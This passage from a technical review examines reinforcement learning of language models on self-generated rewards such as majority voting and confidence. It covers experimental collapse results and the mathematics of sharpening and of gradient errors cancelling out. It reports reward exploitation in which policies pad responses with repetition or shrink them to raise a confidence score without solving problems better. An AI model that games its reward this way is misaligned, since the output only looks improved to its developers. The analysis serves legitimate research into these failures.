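When He and colleagues compared the five rewards, each with its own tuned settings, majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. Neither collapsed within one pass through the data, and both kept label accuracy relatively high. They suggest that majority voting held up because it depends only on the final answer, so changing the other tokens in odd ways doesn't raise the reward. They consider self-certainty gentler than a reward that maximizes probability directly, because it measures distance from a uniform distribution at each position.

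The other three rewards failed in more obvious ways. One was the probability of the whole response, which is a product over its tokens:

$$r_{\text{prob}}(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each token's probability is at most 1, so adding tokens can only lower the product. A response of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each scores about 0.00004. A response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each scores about 0.006, more than 100 times as much, even though the policy was less sure of every token. Under this reward, the policy became confident and its answers became far too short.

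The remaining two rewards take an average over the response instead of a product. Token-level entropy, the negative-entropy reward described earlier, averages the spread of the next-token probabilities. Trajectory-level entropy, despite its name, averages the log-probability of the tokens that the policy actually drew:

$$r_{\text{traj}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

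Average log-probability does not directly penalize length, but the policy can raise it by adding predictable tokens. Suppose a response has 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3. If the policy adds 500 tokens of repeated text that average −0.01, the reward rises from −0.3 to −0.155 even though the solution is no better. In the experiment, the policies trained with these two rewards padded their responses with repetition.

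The same loss of accuracy can thus come from opposite changes in the text, so a developer would have to watch for both repetition and overly short responses to catch it. Entropy falls in both cases, but it also falls early on, while accuracy is improving, so a drop in entropy alone does not mark the turning point.

### Programming problems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can compare short final answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* extends it to programming. Voting is difficult there because two correct programs can look quite different, so the study used four confidence rewards: self-certainty, the two entropy rewards, and probability disparity, the average gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from a larger model's outputs to write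 long chains of reasoning. It trained on 6,753 programming problems, with 64 prompts per step, 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty.

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, peaked at 16.6% at step 30 for the policy trained on token-level entropy and at 15.1% at step 50 for the one trained on trajectory-level entropy. By step 100, accuracy had plateaued or declined under all four confidence rewards, while it had risen steadily to 15.4% in a comparison run that rewarded programs for passing tests. The policy trained on self-certainty did worst, with accuracy down to 9.3% by step 200.

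Meanwhile, the self-certainty of the policies trained on confidence rewards rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2 by step 100, depending on the reward, while it barely changed in the run with tests. Their average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 in the run with tests. Under the confidence rewards, words that signal reasoning became less than half as common, and repetition increased, though from a very low level.

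This result makes it harder to predict from the reward alone how it will fail. He and colleagues suggested that averaging over tokens would probably remove the bias towards short answers that they saw with sequence probability. But all four rewards in the programming study average over tokens, and responses still shrank drastically. The starting model may explain the difference. A long chain of reasoning has many points at which several continuations are plausible, so a model that begins with such chains can raise its average confidence by leaving those points out. Self-certainty also had one of the two slowest declines in mathematics but the steepest in programming, so a slow decline in one setting doesn't guarantee a slow decline in another.

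Shorter responses may account for part of the early gain. Responses in training and in the main evaluation were limited to 8,192 tokens, not far above the initial average, so many early attempts probably hit the limit. With a limit of 16,384 tokens at evaluation, the run trained with tests scored 17.9% at step 80, compared with 14.7% for the best confidence reward. Training first on self-certainty and then on rewards from tests was also not significantly better than training with tests from the start.

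Performance also fell in mathematics, which the policy had not trained on in this experiment. Under probability disparity, the number of 2024 AIME problems that the policy solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 23 of 30 (76.7%) at step 80 to 18 (60.0%) at step 105.

### Different models, different outcomes

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on sets of 1,024 problems from different subjects, with majority voting, self-certainty or reference answers as the reward. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Under majority voting, most models failed to improve. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science problems, then collapsed after 500 steps as the policy converged on a single output. With a batch size of 64, those steps covered about 32,000 prompts, or 31 passes through the data. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also reports that performance under majority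 voting collapses as training proceeds.

Rahman and colleagues also trained models with partly wrong labels. For a chosen share of the problems, they replaced the reference answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models working on mathematics and science kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse once half were wrong. The Qwen results suggest that wrong labels alone are not enough to cause collapse, even when they are mistakes the model tends to make. But the comparison with self-generated rewards is imperfect, because the experiments with wrong labels used 2,048 problems instead of 1,024, and the remaining labels were guaranteed to be right, unlike labels chosen by majority vote.

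### Runs that did not collapse

One model in the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did improve under majority voting, in both mathematics and science. It was trained on about a trillion more tokens of mathematics than the ordinary Qwen2.5 models. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that majority voting can work when a model is already strong in the subject.

The researchers tested this idea on Llama-3.2-3B, whose instruction-tuned version had stayed flat or declined under majority voting. They took the base version, trained it further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. This model improved substantially under majority voting. Training on the same text but fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not help. So a model that fails under a self-generated reward may succeed if it is trained differently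 before reinforcement learning begins.

Knowing mathematics is not enough to prevent collapse, however, since the model that collapsed in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues was the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the one that held up here. The training data may explain the different results. Shafayat and colleagues used the full set of 17,398 problems. Rahman and colleagues first had each model attempt every problem 16 times and kept only those it solved at least once but not every time, which removed problems beyond the model's reach. The filter used reference answers, so the successful run had some help from labels before label-free training began.

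Training on a small set of problems can also be safe. He and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on 128 or fewer problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without the answers, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Training on the test problems like this is called test-time training and accounts for many of the published successes.

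Some of those successes involve larger models. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports that Qwen3-8B rose from 29.1% to 55.8% on the 2024 AIME with a modified reward, in which the model reviews its candidate solutions before choosing a pseudo-label. This was 9.1 points above ordinary majority voting, so ordinary voting must have reached about 46.7%, a gain of more than 17 points. *RESTRAIN*, which penalizes overconfident responses and problems with little agreement, brought models of 4 and 8 billion parameters close to the results of training on reference answers.

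Short runs can also produce good results. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own confidence for only 10 or 20 steps, with 16 samples per problem. Accuracy rose by 21.2 points on MATH-500 and by 13.4 points on the 2024 AIME. This reward is one that He and colleagues classify as sequence probability, which drove their policy towards very short answers. A run of 20 steps can end before the decline begins, so the two results are compatible. Large early gains are also common in this model family. Rahman and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 by 29.7 points using labels for just eight mathematics problems.

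Individual problems can get worse even when average accuracy holds up. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems during test-time training with majority voting. Most of the gain came from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve some of the time. Problems that went from right to wrong outnumbered those the model newly learned to solve, and the damage was irreversible once the vote had settled on a wrong answer. Gains on partly solved problems can outweigh these losses, so the reward may still be reinforcing errors while average accuracy holds steady or rises.

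In the main experiments, only Shafayat and colleagues plot KL divergence alongside accuracy. For the other experiments, the closest thing to a common measure of training is the number of prompts, which the table gives where the batch size is known.

| Model | Training data | Reward | Peak, or start of the fall | Depth of the fall | KL divergence in the main results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 mathematics problems | Majority vote | Peak at about 400–600 steps (6,400–9,600 prompts) | Complete, with one answer for every problem | Yes, per token |
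| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | About 17,000 mathematics problems | Majority vote | Collapse near 1,000 steps (about 70,000 prompts) | Collapse | No |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 17,000 mathematics problems | Self-certainty | No collapse within one pass | Slow decline | No |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 17,000 mathematics problems | Sequence probability | Sooner than with self-certainty | Collapse into very short answers | No |
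| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 17,000 mathematics problems | Token-level or trajectory-level entropy | Sooner than with self-certainty | Collapse into repetition | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6,753 programming problems | Token-level entropy | Peak at step 30 (1,920 prompts) | Plateau or decline from 16.6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6,753 programming problems | Self-certainty | Early in training | Down to 9.3% at step 200 | No |
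| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 science problems | Majority vote | Collapse after 500 steps (32,000 prompts) | Convergence on a single output | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,024 mathematics or science problems | Majority vote | No fall reported | None; accuracy improved | No |

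## What changes when the model supplies its own reward?

A fixed reward determines the best answer to a problem before training begins, but under a self-generated reward the best answer depends on the answers the policy already tends to produce. The difference is easiest to see on a single problem, ignoring the effects of training on other problems. Suppose the policy can give $n$ different final answers, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that add up to 1, where $p_i$ is the total probability of all responses that end in answer $i$.

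### One peak or many

If a fixed reward pays $r_a$ for answer $a$, the expected reward is

$$J_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_a p_a r_a.$$

The expected score is linear in the probabilities. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from answer A to answer B changes it by $0.1\,(r_B - r_A)$, whatever the policy was before. It is highest when all the probability is on the answer with the highest score. Anyone who knows the scores can identify that answer in advance, and two policies with different starting points move toward it as long as both initially give it some probability.

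Now replace the fixed reward with a soft vote, which pays each answer its own probability, so that $r_a = p_a$. This is the share of other samples that would agree with it if the policy drew a great many. The expected reward becomes

$$J_{\text{self}} = \sum_a p_a^2.$$

*Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin et al., 2025) derives the same sum of squared probabilities for whole responses instead of final answers, as the probability that two independent samples are identical. With this sum as the reward, whether a change in the policy raises the reward depends on the policy's current probabilities. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.38, and moving 10 percentage points from the second answer to the first raises it to 0.44. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 also give 0.38, but the same move then lowers the sum to 0.36.

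The sum reaches its maximum of 1 whenever a single answer has all the probability, whichever answer that is. If one of ten possible answers is correct, nine of the ten peaks are at wrong answers. The sum is lowest, at $1/n$, under the uniform policy. An ordinary majority vote has similar peaks. With a very large number of samples, the share of responses that earn the reward equals the largest of the probabilities, which is also 1 whenever a single answer has all the probability.

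### Which peak the gradient climbs

Training programs treat the reward as a constant when they compute an update. The soft vote isn't constant, so it is not obvious that the update climbs $\sum_a p_a^2$ at all. To check, take the full gradient and use the identity $\nabla p_a = p_a \nabla \log p_a$:

$$\nabla \sum_a p_a^2 = 2\sum_a p_a \nabla p_a = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[p_a \nabla \log p_a\big].$$

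The policy gradient with a frozen reward is $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[r_a \nabla \log p_a]$. Setting $r_a = p_a$ gives half of the full gradient, so the update has the same direction and the missing factor of 2 only acts like a smaller learning rate. Li and colleagues leave the 2 out of their derivation, which is harmless for the same reason. Subtracting the average reward to get an advantage doesn't change the expected update.

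The policy therefore climbs, but it could climb towards any of the peaks. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, follow the climb over time. Their model has a number for each answer, called a logit, and it turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The difference between two logits is then $\log(p_a/p_b)$. Under natural policy gradient, the simpler of the two versions they analyze, their equations give

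$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = p_a - p_b.$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $a$ is more likely than $b$, so the most likely answer extends its lead over all the others. Under ordinary policy gradient, the right-hand side becomes $(p_a - p_b)(p_a + p_b - \sum_c p_c^2)$. The sum of squares cannot exceed the largest probability, so the most likely answer still extends its lead. Unless two answers tie exactly for most likely at the start, the initially most likely answer ends up with all the probability.

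Hwang and Hwang prove that the answer with the highest initial probability still wins when a weak additional term pulls the policy towards the uniform one, though that answer's probability then levels off below 1. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the policy concentrates on one answer but not whether it does. Exploration that treats all answers alike also preserves their ranking, so it can keep a correct minority answer among the samples but can't raise it above a wrong majority.

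Two other analyses reach the same conclusion for the hard majority vote. *PowerFlow* (2026) shows that a policy repeatedly optimized for its own expected majority-vote reward ends with all its probability on the answer that was most likely at the start. *Co-RL* (2026) considers a problem with one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer's probability rises on average if it starts above one half and falls towards zero if it starts below. At exactly one half, it stays the same on average, but any small deviation grows. Both results describe the average update and leave out random variation in individual votes.

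### Majority voting round by round

He and colleagues work out how quickly the majority answer takes over. Suppose that each round takes one vote, keeps its rewards constant and trains all the way to the optimum, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ on KL divergence from the policy at the start of the round. (This $\beta$ plays the part of $\lambda$ in the theory of reward models and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in Gao and colleagues' formulas.) By the exponential weighting described earlier, the best policy multiplies the probability of responses with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone and rescales. If $p_k$ is the probability of the majority answer after $k$ rounds, then

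$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

In the second form, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With $\beta = 1$, that factor is about 2.72. A majority answer with a probability of 0.40 starts at odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Its odds rise to 1.81 after one round (a probability of 0.64), 4.93 after two (0.83), and 13.4 after three (0.93). The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer that starts at 0.40 follows the same path.

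The growth continues only because the penalty is measured from a new starting point in every round. If the penalty stays tied to the initial policy, the best policy for the same votes has odds $e^{1/\beta}$ times the initial odds, and further training doesn't raise them. The majority answer in the example would stop at 0.64. With a moving reference, the odds grow by a factor of $e^{k/\beta}$ after $k$ rounds, the same as the optimum under a penalty tied to the initial policy with weight $\beta/k$. Moving the reference therefore has the same effect as loosening the penalty a little more each round. The default training runs by He and colleagues used no KL penalty, so for those runs $\beta$ is better understood as a measure of how far one round can move the policy.

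### The theorem and its assumptions

Real training makes one gradient update per round and covers only part of the distance to the optimum. He and colleagues address this with a theorem that assumes the majority answer stays the same and its probability increases in every round. They conclude that $p_k$ converges to 1 geometrically with rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, meaning that the remaining gap, $1 - p_k$, eventually shrinks by that factor per round. In the limit, the policy produces only responses with the majority answer, in the same relative proportions as the initial policy.

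An increase in every round is not enough to prove that $p_k$ converges to 1. The sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, where each step is half as long as the one before, always increases but only approaches 0.60. The proof in their appendix makes the stronger assumption that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. This rules out the counterexample because the optimum for $\beta = 1$ is about 0.80 when $p_k$ is near 0.60, so the steps could not shrink to zero.

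The stated rate requires more still. It is exact only if every update covers the whole distance. If each update covers a fraction $\eta$ of it, the gap eventually shrinks by a factor of

$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$$

per round. For $\beta = 1$ this is 0.37 when $\eta = 1$ but 0.94 when $\eta = 0.1$, so the slower policy needs about 15 rounds to close as much of the gap as the ideal one closes in a single round. The theorem is therefore good evidence about where majority voting leads on one problem, but it doesn't provide a timetable.

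He and colleagues also checked the assumptions by experiment. They trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 50 steps with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps on every problem and ended above 98% on all four. On one problem, it rose from 12.7% at step 1 to 39.4% at step 10, 91.1% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50. The odds of the majority answer on that problem grew by about 18% per step up to step 10, 32% per step over the next ten, and 14% per step after that. The idealized rule predicts constant growth in the odds, so it matches the direction and the endpoint but only roughly the speed.

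With 1,024 responses, the vote almost always picks the policy's most likely answer. The standard runs in He et al. used only eight responses per problem. An answer with a 12.7% share can easily lose a vote that small, so the assumption that the majority stays constant is much less secure.

### Confidence rewards on single problems

In a proof sketch, He and colleagues extend the argument to several confidence rewards. The argument requires more probable responses to always earn higher rewards, so that they become even more probable. Sequence probability meets this condition by definition, but average log-probability meets it only among responses of equal length. In the earlier padding example, the extra tokens raised the reward even though they lowered the response's total log-probability from −150 to −155. Self-certainty doesn't meet the condition, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because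 a very improbable response can still include positions where the model's distribution is sharply peaked.

He et al. tested for sharpening directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 random problems from MATH-500, each in a separate run of 100 epochs, with average log-probability as the reward and eight responses per update. They tracked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks its most probable next token. In 22 of the 25 runs, training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether the answer was right or wrong. In the other three, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

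The two improvements are consistent with sharpening. In both runs, the sampled response with the highest reward was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong, so the updates favored correct responses that the model could already produce. The greedy answer is only one indication of which answers a policy makes likely. In the run that got worse, the highest-reward response kept switching between correct and wrong. With one small model and 25 problems, the share of flips is only a rough estimate, but the runs offer little evidence that a confidence reward corrects a model's mistakes on the problem it is training on.

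### When two answers start close together

Small groups of samples make the vote uncertain. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one wins a vote of seven samples 39% of the time. Training then rewards that answer, which makes it more likely to win the next vote. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore end with different answers.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. They study problems with a fixed set of one-token answers, such as the letters of a multiple-choice question. Let $\zeta_0 = \log(p_1/p_2)$ be the initial gap between the two leading answers, and let $\eta$ be the step size, which is now the learning rate multiplied by the sensitivity of this gap to the parameters. For small steps and a small gap, their lock-in law is

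$$P(\text{the runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi^c(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The constant $\bar\sigma$ adds up the noise of the votes over the run, with early votes counting most. Once one answer is ahead, its lead tends to compound, so a chance shift at the start has the whole run in which to grow. The same shift later is small compared with the lead that already exists. The contest is usually over long before either answer is close to certain.

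If the two leading answers start exactly tied, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the gap between them equals one unit of noise, $\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$, the runner-up wins 16% of the time, and at two units it wins about 2% of the time. In one simulated question with ten options and eight samples per step, the runner-up won in 30% of runs, as the law predicted. Cutting the step size to a quarter would double the gap in units of noise and reduce that share to about 15%. Smaller steps help the initial leader because the policy responds to an average over more votes. When the steps are small, answers that start below the top two almost never win.

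The law in this form assumes that training can adjust each answer's logit separately. In a neural network, the same parameters produce all the logits, so an update aimed at one answer also moves the others. Near the start of a close contest, the updates push down the trailing answers, which rarely win the vote. If the logit of one of the two leading answers moves closely with theirs, it falls too. The starting point that gives both leaders an even chance then shifts away from a tie, and an answer that starts slightly behind may be more likely to win. Hwang and colleagues measure these connections before training, from the derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, and then add a correction to $\zeta_0$.

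### How well the forecasts did

To test this, Hwang and colleagues selected 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, for each of three models with 1, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In the basic experiment, each run trained on a single question until one letter reached a probability of 95%. Before training, they simulated each run many times, holding the measured connections between the logits constant, and used the results to forecast whether the initial leader would win. They evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Perfect forecasts score 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

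On single questions, the forecasts scored between 0.117 and 0.159, depending on the model and settings. A logistic regression based on the initial gap, the largest initial probability and the entropy did worse by 0.057 to 0.084, even though it was fitted to training outcomes and the simulation used none. The scores exclude questions for which the simulation predicted a nearly certain outcome, so easy cases did not inflate them.

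Correcting for shared parameters made the formula's predictions much more accurate. In runs where the two leaders were expected to stay ahead of the other letters, the corrected formula scored between 0.118 and 0.146 (lower is better), almost as well as the full simulation. The uncorrected formula scored between 0.172 and 0.269, and the worst of these scores is worse than always predicting 50%. In a real network, a small initial lead therefore predicts the winner poorly unless one also knows how the logits move together.

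The probabilities were less reliable than the ranking of the questions. They were too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the largest, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim they are calibrated. The experiments also leave out long reasoning and free-form answers, where most of the evidence on collapse comes from.

Chance can favor the correct answer. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was correct on 113 of the 500 questions, so accuracy would improve if the runner-up won on any of them. But among the 1,792 decided questions in groups that the researchers trained for 300 steps, no letter lost its lead after winning.

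### What sharpening alone predicts

If training moves the model towards its initial majority answer on every problem, accuracy approaches 1 on problems where that answer is correct and 0 on the rest. Average accuracy therefore approaches the initial majority-vote accuracy, which is the share of problems whose most likely answer is correct.

Suppose the majority answer is correct on six of ten problems, where it has a probability of 0.6, and wrong on the other four, where the correct answer has a probability of 0.3. Average accuracy starts at $(6 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.3)/10 = 0.48$ and ends at 0.60, with a gain of 0.24 from the first group and a loss of 0.12 from the second. Accuracy then plateaus because there is nothing left to sharpen.

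Results in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 22.3% on the hardest. After majority-vote training on the test problems, it scored 95.0% and 47.0%. Liao and colleagues also found that wrong majorities were much more common on harder benchmarks. A model can therefore start with similar accuracy on two sets of problems and end with very different accuracy if the correct answer is usually the most common one on the first set but often isn't on the second. The comparison is only suggestive, because training may also have fixed other problems, such as badly formatted answers.

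The curve can peak before it reaches the plateau, because different problems settle at different speeds. The table shows the results of applying the idealized update with $\beta = 1$ to the ten problems above and to a second set in which the six correct majority answers start at 0.8 instead of 0.6. In both sets, the wrong majority answers start at 0.35.

| Round | Average accuracy, correct majorities starting at 0.6 | Average accuracy, correct majorities starting at 0.8 |
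|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Accuracy on the second set rises a little and then returns to its starting value, because the strong correct majorities soon have little probability left to gain while the correct minority answers on the other four problems are still losing it. If the six correct majorities started at 0.9, accuracy would fall from 0.66 to 0.60. Accuracy can end below its starting value in this way only when the initial majority-vote accuracy is lower than the average accuracy of a single sample. When voting beats a single sample, as it does on the first set, the plateau is above the starting value, and a lasting fall below that value must have another cause. If the leading answers start with similar probabilities, the level of the plateau is less certain because the correct answer may or may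 not become the majority answer, but accuracy still reaches a plateau.

The worst collapses go far beyond this. For example, the policy trained by Shafayat and colleagues ended up giving the same answer to every problem. If each problem sharpened independently, this could happen only if that number had been the most common answer to every problem from the start. A policy restricted to its initial majority answers would also still write the kind of solutions it wrote before, but the collapsed policy wrote random tokens.

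In one check, He and colleagues showed that accuracy can fall this way even when the reward doesn't change. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, computed the majority-vote rewards once, and made 1,024 small updates with those rewards held constant. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, while accuracy on the three competition sets dropped to zero. Training used no pseudo-labels from the competition problems, so the model's answers to them could change only through parameter updates made on the training problems.

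## Why does training on many problems first help and then fail?

Sharpening each problem separately can't explain the worst collapses or the largest gains. In one run by Zuo and colleagues, a vote over 64 samples was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems before training, which is about where separate sharpening would level off. After training, a single sample was right more often than that on average, and the vote was right on 85.2%. Both the gains and the collapses must therefore involve the parameters that all problems share.

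### How wrong votes can cancel out

Each training step applies the summed updates from all the problems in a batch to the whole network. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much of the resulting change in a problem's output comes from that problem's own update. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, the share was below 0.4% on the Qwen3 models they tested. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the harm depends on whether many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

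To make this precise, let $G_{\text{ref}}$ be the batch's update with reference answers and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update with majority votes on the same responses. Then

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - s)\,G_{\text{ref}} + E,$$

where $E$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{ref}}$. The number $s$ only shortens the step, much like a smaller learning rate, while $E$ turns it in a different direction. How large $E$ becomes depends on how vectors add. For $B$ vectors with typical length $\ell$ and average alignment $\rho$ (roughly, the average cosine between two of them),

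$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = B\,\ell^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big).$$

The length of the sum grows as $\sqrt{B}$ when $\rho = 0$, as in a random walk, but eventually grows in proportion to $B$ for any positive $\rho$.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, correct updates had an average alignment with one another of about 0.022 on problems where the majority was right. Suppose that 30% of the pseudo-labels in a batch of 256 are wrong and that each error is as long as each correct update. If the errors have no alignment at all, $E$ is about 21% as long as $G_{\text{ref}}$ and turns the step by about 12 degrees. In a batch ten times larger, $E$ would be 7% as long as $G_{\text{ref}}$. But if the errors were as aligned with one another as the correct updates are, $E$ would be at least 30% as long as $G_{\text{ref}}$ at any batch size.

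Wilson and colleagues tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They stored a compressed gradient for every response so that they could compute the update for any reward from the same samples. Two updates based on reference answers but computed from different problems had cosines between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. The cosines for majority-vote updates were within 0.04 of those figures. After a correction for sampling noise, the estimated cosine between the two kinds of update was between 0.997 and 1.013, and every 95% interval included 1. The evidence is weaker for the two Llama models, whose intervals start at 0.92 and 0.94.

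The errors of the vote were no more aligned than those of a random reward. To show that alignment matters more than the error rate, the researchers also deliberately corrupted correct rewards. Flipping each reward with probability $\varepsilon$ changes its expected value from $r$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the average reward removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update gets shorter but keeps its direction. When the researchers flipped 20% of the rewards at random on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the corrected cosine was 1.01. It dropped to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by a common rule, choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses. When they flipped about 30% by this rule, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

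A learned reward model scored 0.982 in the same test, and self-certainty, adjusted for response length, scored 0.969. Both shortfalls are small but statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues attribute them to these rewards favoring the same kind of response on every problem, which makes their errors add up from the first step.

The main comparison leaves out problems on which the policy's responses were all correct or all wrong, because reference answers produce no update on them. These made up 92 of the 256 problems in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. The vote often still produces an update on such problems, and if every response is wrong, that update can only reinforce a wrong answer. Including them left the corrected cosine at 0.985, with a wide interval, but raised the length of $E$ from 43% to 75% of $G_{\text{ref}}$. Cancellation therefore works less well on data with many problems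 the model can't solve.

### From one update to a whole run

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with votes and once with reference answers. The initial model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training with votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Almost none of these problems were in the training data, so the improvement must have come from updates on other problems.

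Training on reference answers still gave a better result. Over the same 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on all of MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on votes and to 84.5% with training on reference answers. This may be partly because the errors don't cancel completely from step to step. The average cosine between the errors of two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. Over the nine steps measured, the accumulated error grew slightly faster than a random walk. These nine steps are a short stretch of one run, and the researchers did not analyze the steps after step 15, when the policy's entropy rose sharply.

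Cancellation can't fully explain the early gains, because accuracy can improve even when nearly every vote is wrong. He et al. sampled 64 responses to each problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, picked 32 problems on which a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes, and trained on them with majority voting. One or two of the votes matched the reference answer at a few early steps, and none did after step 100. Scores on the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC still went up, although the paper shows the gains only in a plot.

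In another experiment, they trained on six problems one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. For each of the six, the highest-reward response was usually wrong, yet the model's greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Those two were favorable choices because they were also the ones the model had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly.

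A likely source of such gains is a habit that helps on every problem, such as ending with an answer that the program can extract. In the reference-answer run by Wilson and colleagues, a third of the responses at step 1 had no such answer, and by step 8 that share had halved. These responses earn nothing under either reward, so even when the vote picks the wrong number, the reward favors responses with an extractable answer. This would also explain why gains come early, since the policy can learn the habit only once.

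### How many problems it takes

The same parameter sharing can also do harm, and whether it does depends heavily on the number of problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Each run took 600 steps of 32 problems, so the policy saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions with different random seeds, every run on 512 problems collapsed and none on 32 did. Training on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC was stable too, and it also improved scores on the 2024 AIME.

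Training on fewer problems moved the policy less. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the initial policy was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. These figures are probably averages per token, although the paper's formula is for whole responses. With 32 problems, the policy ended up giving nearly the same answer to a problem every time. A whole-response divergence of 0.057 nats would allow that only if the majority answers had about 94% of the probability before training.

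He et al. suggest that a small set leads the policy to memorize a few answers without changing its general behavior. The KL measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it, because a larger divergence could be either a cause or a result of collapse. Small sets also run out of training signal sooner, because a problem stops affecting the update once all eight responses to it agree. In a set of 32 problems, this can happen to every problem early in the run, but a set of thousands always has some on which the responses still disagree.

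### A race between two kinds of change

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this difference into a mathematical model. Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −. The policy gives + with probability $p$, which corresponds to a logit $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training draws three samples per problem ($K = 3$) and rewards the majority answer. On average, an update on the problem then moves $z$ in proportion to

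$$F = p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1).$$

This drift is positive when + leads and negative when − leads, so the leading answer gains, as in the single-problem models. It is 0 at $p = 0.5$, peaks at about 0.096 when $p = 0.79$, and falls towards 0 as $p$ approaches 1.

The problems also share a parameter $v$, so that the logit of problem $i$ is $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. The number $u_i$ affects only that problem, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared part. (It has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient written $\lambda$ earlier.) In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a certain number or answer format. With learning rate $\eta$ and time $t$ counted in updates, the average change is

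$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \eta\left[\frac{F(z_i)}{N} + \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle\right],$$

where $\langle F \rangle$ is the average drift over all problems. The first term is divided by $N$ because $u_i$ moves only when problem $i$ comes up. The second isn't, because $v$ moves at every update, whichever problems are in the batch.

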